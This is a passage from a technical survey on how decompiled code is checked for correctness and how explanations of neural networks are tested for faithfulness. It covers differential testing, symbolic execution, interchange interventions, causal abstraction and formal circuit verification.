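$$(\mathit{len} <_{\text{unsigned}} 64) \ne (\mathit{len} <_{\text{signed}} 64)$$

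It would return a counterexample such as $\mathit{len} = 2^{31}$. If it could show that no counterexample exists, the two versions would agree on all $2^{32}$ lengths.

The order in the table is only approximate, because the strength of a check also depends on what it compares. A solver that compares only return values can miss a wrong write to memory that an ordinary test would catch.

### Code that compiles but doesn't work

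In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how often decompiled code that recompiles also behaves like the original. They compiled 240 small test functions into 640 binaries and decompiled them. A language model then had up to 50 rounds of repairs to make each result compile. With IDA as the decompiler and GLM-4.7 making the repairs, 445 of the binaries could be rebuilt. Only 15 of those printed exactly the same output as the original, and another 117 got part of it right. Each binary contains many test functions, so a single mistake can prevent an exact match, and the repairs may have introduced some of the mistakes.

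A reader who chooses the more readable of two decompiled versions can pick the incorrect one. For example, one of the test functions takes five signed integers and returns the position of the first that isn't greater than zero. angr's version is a tidy chain of `if` and `else if`, but it declares all five parameters unsigned, so it treats −1 as a large positive number and gives the wrong answer. Ghidra's version is harder to read because it has an assignment inside a condition and ends with `return (0 < e) + 4`, which gives 5 if `e` is positive and 4 if it isn't. But it is correct on every input tested, including the negative ones.

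### Testing decompilers with generated programs

Decompiler testers borrowed their first methods from compiler testing. Compiler testers can take a program and some inputs, change code that those inputs never reach, and check that the compiled variant gives the same results. DecFuzzer applied this idea to decompilers, but it couldn't handle records and tested only code compiled without optimisation.

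Yang and Nagy (2025), in *BIN2WRONG*, vary much more at once. In their test cases, the first byte selects one of six compilers, the next 2,047 switch that compiler's options on or off, and the rest is a C program. The tool, Bin2Wrong, makes random changes to all three parts and then does the following:

1. Compile the program and decompile the resulting binary.
2. Repair simple syntax errors in the output and recompile it.
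3. Run the original and the recompiled program, and compare checksums of their global variables.

The programs take no input, so a single run is enough to compare them. If the checksums differ, the decompiler has changed the program's behaviour.

Bin2Wrong found 48 new bugs in seven decompilers, and developers have confirmed 30 of them. The other 18 were in RetDec and Relyze, whose developers didn't reply. Most of the bugs (33) concerned variables, types and values. For example, Binary Ninja sometimes turned signed comparisons into unsigned ones. Only five bugs concerned control structure.

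One of the control-structure bugs had the largest consequences. Suppose `var` is 0 when a program reaches this `switch`:

```c
switch (var) {
    case 0:  var = 5; break;
    case 1:  one();   break;
    case 2:  two();   break;
    default: idx = 0;
}
```

In simplified form, Binary Ninja's output was:

```c
if (var == 2) {
    two();
} else {
    if (var == 0) var = 5;
    if (var == 1) one();
    if (var > 2)  idx = 0;
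}
```

The source runs only the first case. The decompiled version sets `var` to 5, so the last test succeeds too and the program also changes `idx`. Binary Ninja's earlier intermediate representation was correct, with the tests nested using `else`, but the decompiler introduced the error when it produced more readable code. The developers rated the bug as high severity and redesigned the part of the decompiler that structures control flow. The faulty output contains no `goto`, so counting `goto` statements, the usual measure of structuring, would not have revealed the bug.

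Bin2Wrong can't check code that doesn't recompile. Its syntax repairs raised the average recompilation rate from 11.6% to 47.8%, which still leaves more than half of the output unchecked. Its changes to the source also don't cover records or arrays, although recovering records is one of the harder parts of decompilation.

### Looking for differences with a solver

D-Helix, the tool that Zou and colleagues built, needs no source code, so it can test a decompiler on any binary. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and follows both sides of each branch. This gives a formula for the return value. For the original `fits`, the formula is "1 if `len` is below 64 as an unsigned number, otherwise 0".

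D-Helix checks decompiled code against the decompiler's lifted code. It recompiles each decompiled function separately, using the compiler's error messages to repair the code for up to ten rounds. It then builds one formula from the lifted code and another from the recompiled code, and uses a solver to determine whether any arguments make the two return values differ. This method can't find mistakes made during lifting, because they affect both formulas.

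Zou and colleagues ran D-Helix on 2,004 binaries and object files, from which Ghidra and angr decompiled about 93,000 functions. The numbers shrink at each step:

| | Ghidra | angr |
|---|---|---|
| Functions decompiled | 55,400 | 37,600 |
| Recompiled after repairs | 40,129 | 16,910 |
| Checked by the solver | 36,628 | 15,877 |

D-Helix could therefore check a little over half of the functions. It found 4,515 that were wrong, about nine-tenths of them from angr. The wrong functions made up roughly 1% of those it checked from Ghidra and 26% of those from angr. Zou and colleagues traced the errors they analysed to 25 bugs, 17 of them new. Angr's count is high partly because some of its functions had no body, an obvious failure found in 30% of a sample of 500 of its wrong functions.

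D-Helix looks for the cause of an error by switching the decompiler's rules on and off until the output becomes correct. Ghidra has 151 rules, which allow $2^{151}$ combinations. D-Helix first tries combinations that have fixed earlier errors, then changes one rule at a time, and then pairs of rules, of which there are 11,325. This fixed 72 of Ghidra's 443 wrong functions and none of angr's. Many of the remaining errors came from ordinary programming mistakes elsewhere in the decompiler, which switching rules could not fix.

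In one of the successful cases, Ghidra had turned a comparison with 128 into a comparison with −128. The error took three steps:

1. One rule rewrote `128 <= c` as `127 < c`.
2. Another noticed that 127 fits in a signed byte and shortened the constant to 8 bits.
3. A pass meant to make the code more readable reversed the condition to `c < 128`. But 128 doesn't fit in a signed byte, and the same 8 bits mean −128.

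Each step is reasonable on its own, and disabling either of the first two rules removes the error. Developers would struggle to find such a combination by reading the rules one at a time.

D-Helix compares only return values, so it misses errors when a function writes the wrong data to memory but returns the right value. It treats global variables as constants and doesn't support floating-point arithmetic. If symbolic execution takes too long, D-Helix stops loops after about two iterations. It also replaces each call to another function with a stand-in that adds up the lowest bytes of the arguments. When Zou and colleagues checked samples by hand, D-Helix's verdicts were mostly right, with an average F1 score of about 97%. But because of these simplifications, finding no difference doesn't prove that two functions are equivalent.

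### What proofs cover

A proof can rule out differences, but only for restricted programs or a restricted kind of difference. FoxDec restricts the programs, and uses formal methods to produce C code that provably preserves the behaviour of the binary. According to Zou and colleagues, it assumes that the binary has no global variables or indirect branches, which excludes most ordinary software, including any program with a `switch` that looks up its target in a table. FoxDec's developers also ran the simplest check, compiling its output with different compilers, versions and optimisation levels, as Abusabha and Hwang report.

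Zhang, Kappé and colleagues (2025), in *CF-GKAT*, restrict the kind of difference instead. Their system, CF-GKAT, decides whether two programs are trace equivalent, meaning that they always perform the same actions in the same order. It treats actions and tests as unknown symbols. For example, it can show that these two programs are equivalent for any actions `p` and `q` and any test `t`:

```text
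L0: if not t, goto L1        while t:
    p                            p
    if t, goto L1                if t, break
    q                            q
    goto L0
L1:
```

Both programs stop immediately if `t` is false. Otherwise, they perform `p` and test `t` again, since `p` may have changed it. If `t` is now true, they stop. If not, they perform `q` and start over. The left-hand program resembles the input to a structuring algorithm, and the right-hand program is the output it should produce.

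No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs give the same output on every input. CF-GKAT makes the problem decidable by ignoring what the actions mean, and the check takes nearly linear time if the number of tests is fixed. However, it can't show that `i += 1` and `i++` do the same thing.

To get around this, Zhang and colleagues replaced every action and test in a program with a numbered call before compiling it. They tried this on a number-factoring function from GNU Coreutils. Ghidra's output had three more `goto`s than the original, but once the output had been partly cleaned up by hand, the checker confirmed in a fraction of a second that the control flow was the same. They could convert 807 of the 1,425 functions in Coreutils to this form, though they report a decompilation result for only one. The numbered calls also hide data errors. In `fits`, a numbered call would have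 replaced the faulty comparison, so the mistake would never have appeared.

If someone proved that the algorithm always works, nobody would need to check its outputs one at a time. In a second paper, *CF-GKAT*, Van Koevering, Silva and colleagues (2026) give a complete set of laws for deciding when programs with `goto` and `break` are equivalent. This equivalence is stricter than trace equivalence because it also compares the actions in runs that never finish. They use the laws to prove that a known method for removing `goto`s is correct whenever it moves a jump into a loop, and they checked the proof by computer. Even simple transformations can go wrong without such checks. They took one of their examples from a published paper and found that a diagram there connected the branches incorrectly.

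### Recompiling to identical bytes

If decompiled code compiles to exactly the bytes of the original, it must behave the same way when built with that compiler, so no tests or solver are needed. Shypula and colleagues used this check in Decaf, ignoring only the addresses that the linker fills in later. Decaf found an exact match for 38.0% of optimised functions without symbols when given one attempt at each, and for 70.9% when given 32.

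The check works only if the analyst knows which compiler and settings produced the binary, or can find them by trial and error. Correct code often compiles to different instructions, so a failure to match is weak evidence that a candidate is wrong. A near match is also weak evidence that it is right. In one of Shypula and colleagues' examples, a correct candidate and an incorrect one were equally far from the original when compared byte by byte. Decaf therefore uses its second model to choose when no candidate matches exactly.

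An exact match doesn't validate everything a reader sees, either. It doesn't distinguish `nth` from `sum`, which compiled to the same code, or show that an invented name such as `get_shape` is accurate.

### Fluent code and hidden errors

Language-model decompilers make execution checks more important, because their mistakes are harder to see. When Ghidra can't determine a type, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4`, whereas a language model tends to guess a plausible type.

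Shypula and colleagues compared several systems on ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with tests. For optimised functions without symbols, the results were:

| System | Passes the tests | Identical bytes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Idioms | 26.0% | 19.1% |
| Ghidra | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| Ghidra with declarations added | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Decaf, one attempt | 59.1% | 38.0% |
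| Decaf, chosen from 32 attempts | 83.9% | 70.9% |

Ghidra's pass rate more than doubled when Shypula and colleagues exported the declarations its output needed to compile. Most of its apparent errors therefore came from missing context rather than wrong behaviour. With the declarations included, Ghidra came close to Decaf's best result on the tests, although its code resembled the source less than Decaf's did.

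Decompiled code can pass every supplied test and still behave differently from the original. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) generated new inputs by fuzzing the original function, which means changing inputs at random and keeping those that reach new code. They ran the decompiled version on the same inputs and compared the two versions' return values, writes to memory and global variables. Across eight systems, 4.9% of the functions that had passed every supplied test behaved differently on the new inputs, and 13% did for the worst system.

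One of these functions, `decode6`, converts an index into a column and a row on a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. SK2Decompile, a language-model system, used one variable for both the fixed width of 6 and the width of the current band. Its version passed all ten supplied tests because none of them covers the last band, where the two widths differ. For index 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the original gives column 12 and row 6, but SK2Decompile's version gives column 8 and row −2, which is outside the grid. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version agreed with the original on only 70, while the unpolished output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays agreed on all 100.

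Liu, Raff and Micinski also tested functions from GitHub libraries. When the strongest language model rewrote Ghidra's output, the share of functions that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original on every generated input fell from 74% to 62%. Nearly all of Ghidra's failures were easy to see because the code didn't compile. After the rewrite, more than a quarter of all the functions compiled but behaved differently from the original.

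In a separate test on functions with known security flaws, up to a tenth of the functions a system decompiled did not reproduce a crash that occurred in the original. This is especially serious for analysts who decompile software to find such flaws.

Newer systems run the code as part of decompilation. *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee et al., 2026) tested recent methods on 45,000 samples and rated Agent4Decompile the best at recovering code that compiles and behaves correctly. Agent4Decompile gives a language model the compiler errors and the results of running the code, and the model revises its answer. The researchers warn that functions tested in isolation can compile with the wrong parameters or return type, so the rest of the program can't call them properly. Comparing systems is difficult because recent papers use 53 different metrics.

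The choice of metric matters more once developers train models on it. Liu, Raff and Micinski point out that SK2Decompile's training rewarded code that compiled and had suitable names, but never checked whether it behaved like the original. According to *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026), D-LiFT (2025) trains a language model with a score that counts readability only if the code compiles and passes a check by symbolic execution. Wrong code therefore gets no credit for readability, provided that the check detects the error.

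## Checking that an explanation matches the network

Decompiled code is correct if it behaves like the binary. An explanation of a neural network has to meet a further condition, because it describes how the network arrives at its answers. Comparing outputs can't test this, since different algorithms can give the same outputs. A program can find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, as `max` does, or it can use a formula:

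$$\max(x, y) = \tfrac12\big(x + y + |x - y|\big)$$

Someone decompiling a binary could accept either version. But if a network uses the formula, it's wrong to say it picks one of the two numbers, even though no input-output test would reveal the mistake. Interpretability researchers therefore change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### Swapping a value between inputs

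The example in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* is a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, using three hidden neurons. Suppose a researcher thinks that neuron L3 holds $a+b$, that L1 holds $c$, and that L2 does nothing. The test of L3 has three steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 3, 5. It outputs 9.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and record the value of L3. If the explanation is right, this value stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
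3. Run the base input again, but replace L3's value with the recorded one.

The explanation predicts an output of 9 + 5 = 14. The network's normal outputs for the two inputs are 9 and 15, so an output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds $a+b$. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

Now imagine a second network that adds just as well but holds $a+c$ in L3 and $b$ in L1. Swapping L3 gives different results:

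| Base | Source | Predicted output | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\big]$$

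Here $N(b_i, s_i)$ is the network's output on base $b_i$ after a swap from source $s_i$, and $A(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The first network scores 100% and the second scores 25%, although both always add correctly. The second network matches the prediction in the third row by coincidence, so a reliable score needs many varied pairs.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory behind this test. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, along with a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. It ignores any neurons left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if a researcher can intervene first and translate afterwards, or translate first and then intervene, with the same result:

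$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network and $N_i$ is the state of the whole network after that intervention. The function $\tau$ translates network states into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions.

Program analysts already use a special case of this, called abstract interpretation. It replaces a program's exact values with simplified ones and requires the simplified operations to agree with the real ones, as in TIE's value-set analysis. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstract interpretation fits their definition when each simplified variable corresponds to a single program variable. Neural networks need the general version because one variable can be spread over many neurons.

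Another of their examples is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers using three neurons:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \\
&\text{output} = \tfrac12(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)
\end{aligned}
$$

Geiger and colleagues simplify the network by removing $y_3$, merging $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable, and then reducing that variable to a bit that records whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The result returns $x_1$ if the bit is 1 and $x_2$ if it is 0, which is essentially the `if` statement in `max`.

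This program agrees with the network on every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network. But it fails an interchange intervention on the bit. If the base is 3, 9 and the source is 7, 3, then in the source $y_1$ is 4 and $y_2$ is 0, so the bit is 1, and the program predicts an output of 3, the first number of the base. The network outputs $\tfrac12(4 + 0 + 12) = 8$, because it uses the size of the difference between the numbers, which the bit doesn't record. The formula with $|x - y|$ correctly predicts 8, so it describes this network better than the `if` statement does.

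Each swapped-in value is one that the network produces on a real input. Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations can create values that no real input produces. Researchers may then find a direction that controls the output, even though the activations never vary along it on real inputs. Geiger and colleagues note that such a direction can show how to control the network without showing how it reasons.

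### Learning where a variable is stored

In the adding network, each variable has its own neuron. But a network can also store its variables along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes the logical AND of two bits after rotating the pair by 20 degrees, so that each neuron holds a mixture of both bits.

Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0. A researcher swaps the first neuron, hoping to change only the first bit. The AND of 1 and 1 is 1, so the output should be 1. But the network's final sum is 1.77 when it needs to be exactly 2, so the network outputs 0. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the output is 1 as predicted.

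Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, and let $S$ be a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The activations after a swap are

$$h' = Q\big(S\,Q^\top h_{\text{source}} + (I - S)\,Q^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $Q$ until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. $Q$ is an alignment map because it determines which part of the network stands for which variable. The researcher still has to propose the algorithm, and there is no systematic way to choose candidates.

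### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research published in 2022, makes all the changes that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. For the adding network and the input 1, 3, 5, it makes three replacements:

- L3 should depend only on $a+b$, so its new value comes from another input with the same $a+b$, such as 2, 2, 8.
- L1 should depend only on $c$, so its new value comes from another input that ends in 5, such as 7, 1, 5.
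- L2 should have no effect, so its new value can come from any input.

If the explanation is right, the network still outputs 9. In a deeper network, the method works back from the output and makes such replacements at every step. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains, averaged over many random replacements.

A vague explanation can pass too easily, so a good score means more when the explanation rules out more. Under an explanation in which L3 depends on $a$ and $b$ separately, the new value must come from an input with the same $a$ and $b$, which is a much weaker test. An explanation in which every component depends on the entire input allows no real replacements, so it always passes.

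Most decompiler checks compare what two programs do, while interchange interventions and causal scrubbing also test how a network computes its output. But these methods cover the possible inputs no more thoroughly than testing on many generated inputs does, because they also rely on samples.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the general definition allows any reversible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test becomes empty without a restriction on the map. For any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes the two fit perfectly. The proof has five assumptions:

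- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. They show that, ignoring rounding, the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third may fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

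Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it sets the activations to ones that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, so the fit gives no information about the network.

To see whether training could find such maps, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task gives a small network four items and asks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. For an algorithm that computes whether each pair matches, IIA fell in the third layer with linear maps but not with nonlinear ones, so the drop that seemed to show where the network keeps this information depended on the type of map. The most complex map scored over 80%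 even on networks with random weights. However, IIA for an algorithm that first copies one of the items stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

The other main task was identifying indirect objects. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four Pythia models tested, with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest had learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

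Someone testing a decompiler would have a similar problem if they let a language model repair the decompiled code without limit. The repaired program might work only because the language model could write such a program itself.

The natural response is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. A linear map such as a rotation can isolate a plane as well as a single direction, so it could find the circle on which language models place the days of the week.

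In the 410-million-parameter model, the scores of linear maps rose as the model got better at the task during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly throughout. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Testing on unfamiliar data also helps. The nonlinear map scored low when the test sentences contained names it hadn't seen in training.

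### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass even when the allowed maps are simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that met the usual standards in networks small enough to search almost completely. The first network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

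Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons as logic gates, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

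One neuron can often be interpreted as several different logic gates, depending on the cutoff above which its activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs, and its activation is the number of inputs that equal 1. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

The number of possible explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209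 valid circuits.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for language models. Apart from random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so it provides little evidence for choosing between explanations. A language model provides far more evidence but also allows far more explanations, and nobody has shown that the extra evidence is enough to offset the extra explanations.

TRex makes a similar argument about types, since several source programs can compile to the same binary. This does little harm to decompiler users because all those programs behave the same. But two explanations of a network can fit every test so far and still predict different results for an untried intervention. Someone who edits the network based on the wrong explanation may get an unexpected result.

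Méloux and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the number of explanations in their later "dead salmon" paper. Researchers can restrict what counts as an acceptable explanation when many predictive models fit the same data. They can also use more varied interventions when a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. Adding an intervention can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but can't enlarge it. If several remain, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting them all.

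### Two algorithms for modular addition

Networks that give the same answers can also have learned different algorithms. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that small transformers learn for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the days of the week. Both place the numbers on a circle. With seven numbers, $a$ is at the angle $2\pi a/7$.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

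$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

The "pizza" algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers instead. Three pairs with the same sum show how it works:

| Numbers | Sum after wrapping | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 77° | 0.90 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 77° | 0.22 |
| 4 and 6 | 3 | 257° | 0.62 |

The directions 77° and 257° are opposite, so all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the line.

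The pizza algorithm gives a weak signal for 0 and 3 because their midpoint is close to the centre of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. The clock algorithm avoids this weakness because its result depends only on the sum. Measuring how signal strength varies between pairs with the same sum can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, while comparing their final answers can't.

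### Running the method on a random network

As a control, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, like Sutter and colleagues' random Pythia models. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, the original result is not evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrate this with a randomly initialised version of BERT, an older language model. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Although the network had not been trained, some correlations passed the usual test of statistical significance, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

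The correlations are easy to dismiss because they should disappear after the standard correction for running many tests. The classifier's success is harder to interpret because a random network can scramble a sentence without destroying the information in it, so a classifier may still detect the sentiment. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network computes or uses it.

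Researchers can also use more specific controls, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. Méloux and colleagues note that 20 random versions are enough for a basic significance test. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps would fail such a test, because no trained model can score higher than a random one that reaches 100%.

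Decompilers can make the same kind of mistake. A disassembler that treats image data as code will print plausible instructions for much of it.

### Searching every input in a region

Some researchers have replaced samples with formal guarantees. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit $C$ to match the full network $G$ on every input $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given input $x$:

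$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

To check a circuit against the network, researchers connect both to the same input and use a neural-network verifier to determine whether their outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. D-Helix checks decompiled functions in much the same way.

Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary search that tests circuits on sampled inputs. Both searches delete one component at a time for as long as the circuit passes. The results are averages over 100 circuits for each dataset:

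| Images | Size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Size, certified search | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

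Circuit size is the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of filters (small pattern detectors) for the rest. The sampled searches took less than a second, but more than half of the circuits they found failed on some input close to the ones used to find them. The certified circuits never failed in this way and were only slightly larger.

A second guarantee is that the circuit stays close to the full network whatever values ablation gives the removed components, as long as the network can produce those values from inputs in a chosen region. Circuits found with zero ablation met this guarantee 38% to 58% of the time, depending on the dataset, and those found with mean ablation met it 33% to 63% of the time. Certifying the guarantee took up to 90 minutes per circuit, and the largest certified circuits averaged about 66 filters.

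This corresponds to the solver check on the decompiler's ladder, but only for small regions of the input space. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Their guarantee also applies only to the circuit's output, not to whether a person has interpreted the circuit correctly.

Nor does the guarantee make a circuit unique, as their toy network shows. It combines six components by XOR, and its output always equals the input $x_2$. Four of the components are

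$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$$

The circuit with $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is correct because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel. Deleting any one of the three breaks it, so a search that removes components one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would stop there. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is correct by itself. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is also correct, since $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$. It shares no components with the circuit containing only $v_1$, yet both are correct on every input and neither contains an unnecessary component.

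Hadad and colleagues prove that deleting components one at a time avoids the first problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Their two guarantees together have this property under certain conditions on the regions and the network's activations. The second problem remains, because a search can still end at either $v_1$ or the pair.

### Proving how accurate a network is

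*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of networks to prove that they reach a certain accuracy. The networks are transformers that output the largest of several numbers, and they have one attention layer and no MLPs.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes $64^4$ runs, about 17 million, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation can shorten the proof. For example, if the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can calculate how much the smaller numbers could interfere, without checking every list.

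*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how the method can evaluate explanations from any source. A verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A poor explanation leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer proof. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network better made proofs shorter, and that the tightness of the guarantee could measure how faithful an explanation is.

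The main obstacle to building a proof from an explanation is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out small parts of the computation that have no clear pattern, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in each. For example, if 100 leftover terms can each raise or lower a score by 0.01, independent errors would typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof must allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of strict guarantees.

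This belongs with proofs in the ranking of decompiler checks, but it proves less than equivalence. A guarantee of 95% accuracy would not show which inputs make up the other 5%.

### Networks with known algorithms

Bin2Wrong tests decompilers on generated programs whose correct behaviour is known. Interpretability researchers can similarly test their methods on networks that run a known algorithm. Tracr can compile such networks, but their weights are mostly zeros, unlike those of trained networks.

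Stanford AI Lab describes interchange intervention training, which produces more realistic networks by training them on swaps as well as ordinary examples. In the adding network, the correct answer for 1, 3, 5 becomes 14 when L3 takes the value it has for 4, 5, 6. Training on such swaps pushes the network to store $a+b$ in L3. InterpBench, a collection that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, uses a stricter version that also stops components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

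Mueller and colleagues included an InterpBench model, whose circuit is known, in their benchmark. Exact patching had scored well on faithfulness, reproducing GPT-2 small's behaviour almost perfectly, but it recovered the known circuit in the InterpBench model less well than random edges did. The reference circuit can also be wrong, as in Miller and colleagues' Tracr example.

Sun and Toneva used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make the transformer versions of their six RASP programs. All the transformers were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their answers alone which program each one ran, but the similarity scores still separated sorting from counting.

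Scores for ordinary language models are harder to interpret. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, and got a score of 0.48, slightly higher than the average of 0.43 for two different sorting programs. Nobody knows how much the two processes in GPT-2 have in common, so the score can't be checked.

Even when a network is built for testing, its algorithm is "known" in a weaker sense than a compiled program's is. Training can make the intended algorithm pass every causal test, but Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that other algorithms may pass too. A method that returned one of these would count as wrong on the benchmark, even though no causal test could distinguish its answer from the intended one.

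## Where the comparison fails

Nobody specified an algorithm for an ordinary language model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers design only the training process, through which the network learns its capabilities. A decompiler works on a program that a person usually wrote and a compiler then translated in known steps. Interpretability researchers have neither advantage, though they have others that reverse engineers lack.

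### No source program

An analyst who decompiles a binary can usually assume that a readable version exists because a programmer wrote one, but a trained network may not have one.

A counting argument shows how strong the assumption is. Identifying one of $2^n$ networks that all behave differently takes $n$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{n-19}$ programs of up to $n-20$ bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 of these networks can have a program that short.

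Trained networks aren't a random sample, however, and training does sometimes produce short algorithms. Small transformers could store every answer for modular addition, but they learn a rule based on points on a circle. Huang and colleagues also recovered short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the networks could handle longer inputs.

Even a short program may be one that nobody would think of writing. Sharkey and colleagues note that a person might do modular addition with simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. They also cite image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide. Others recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, so an accurate decompilation of those models would have to include the fingers.

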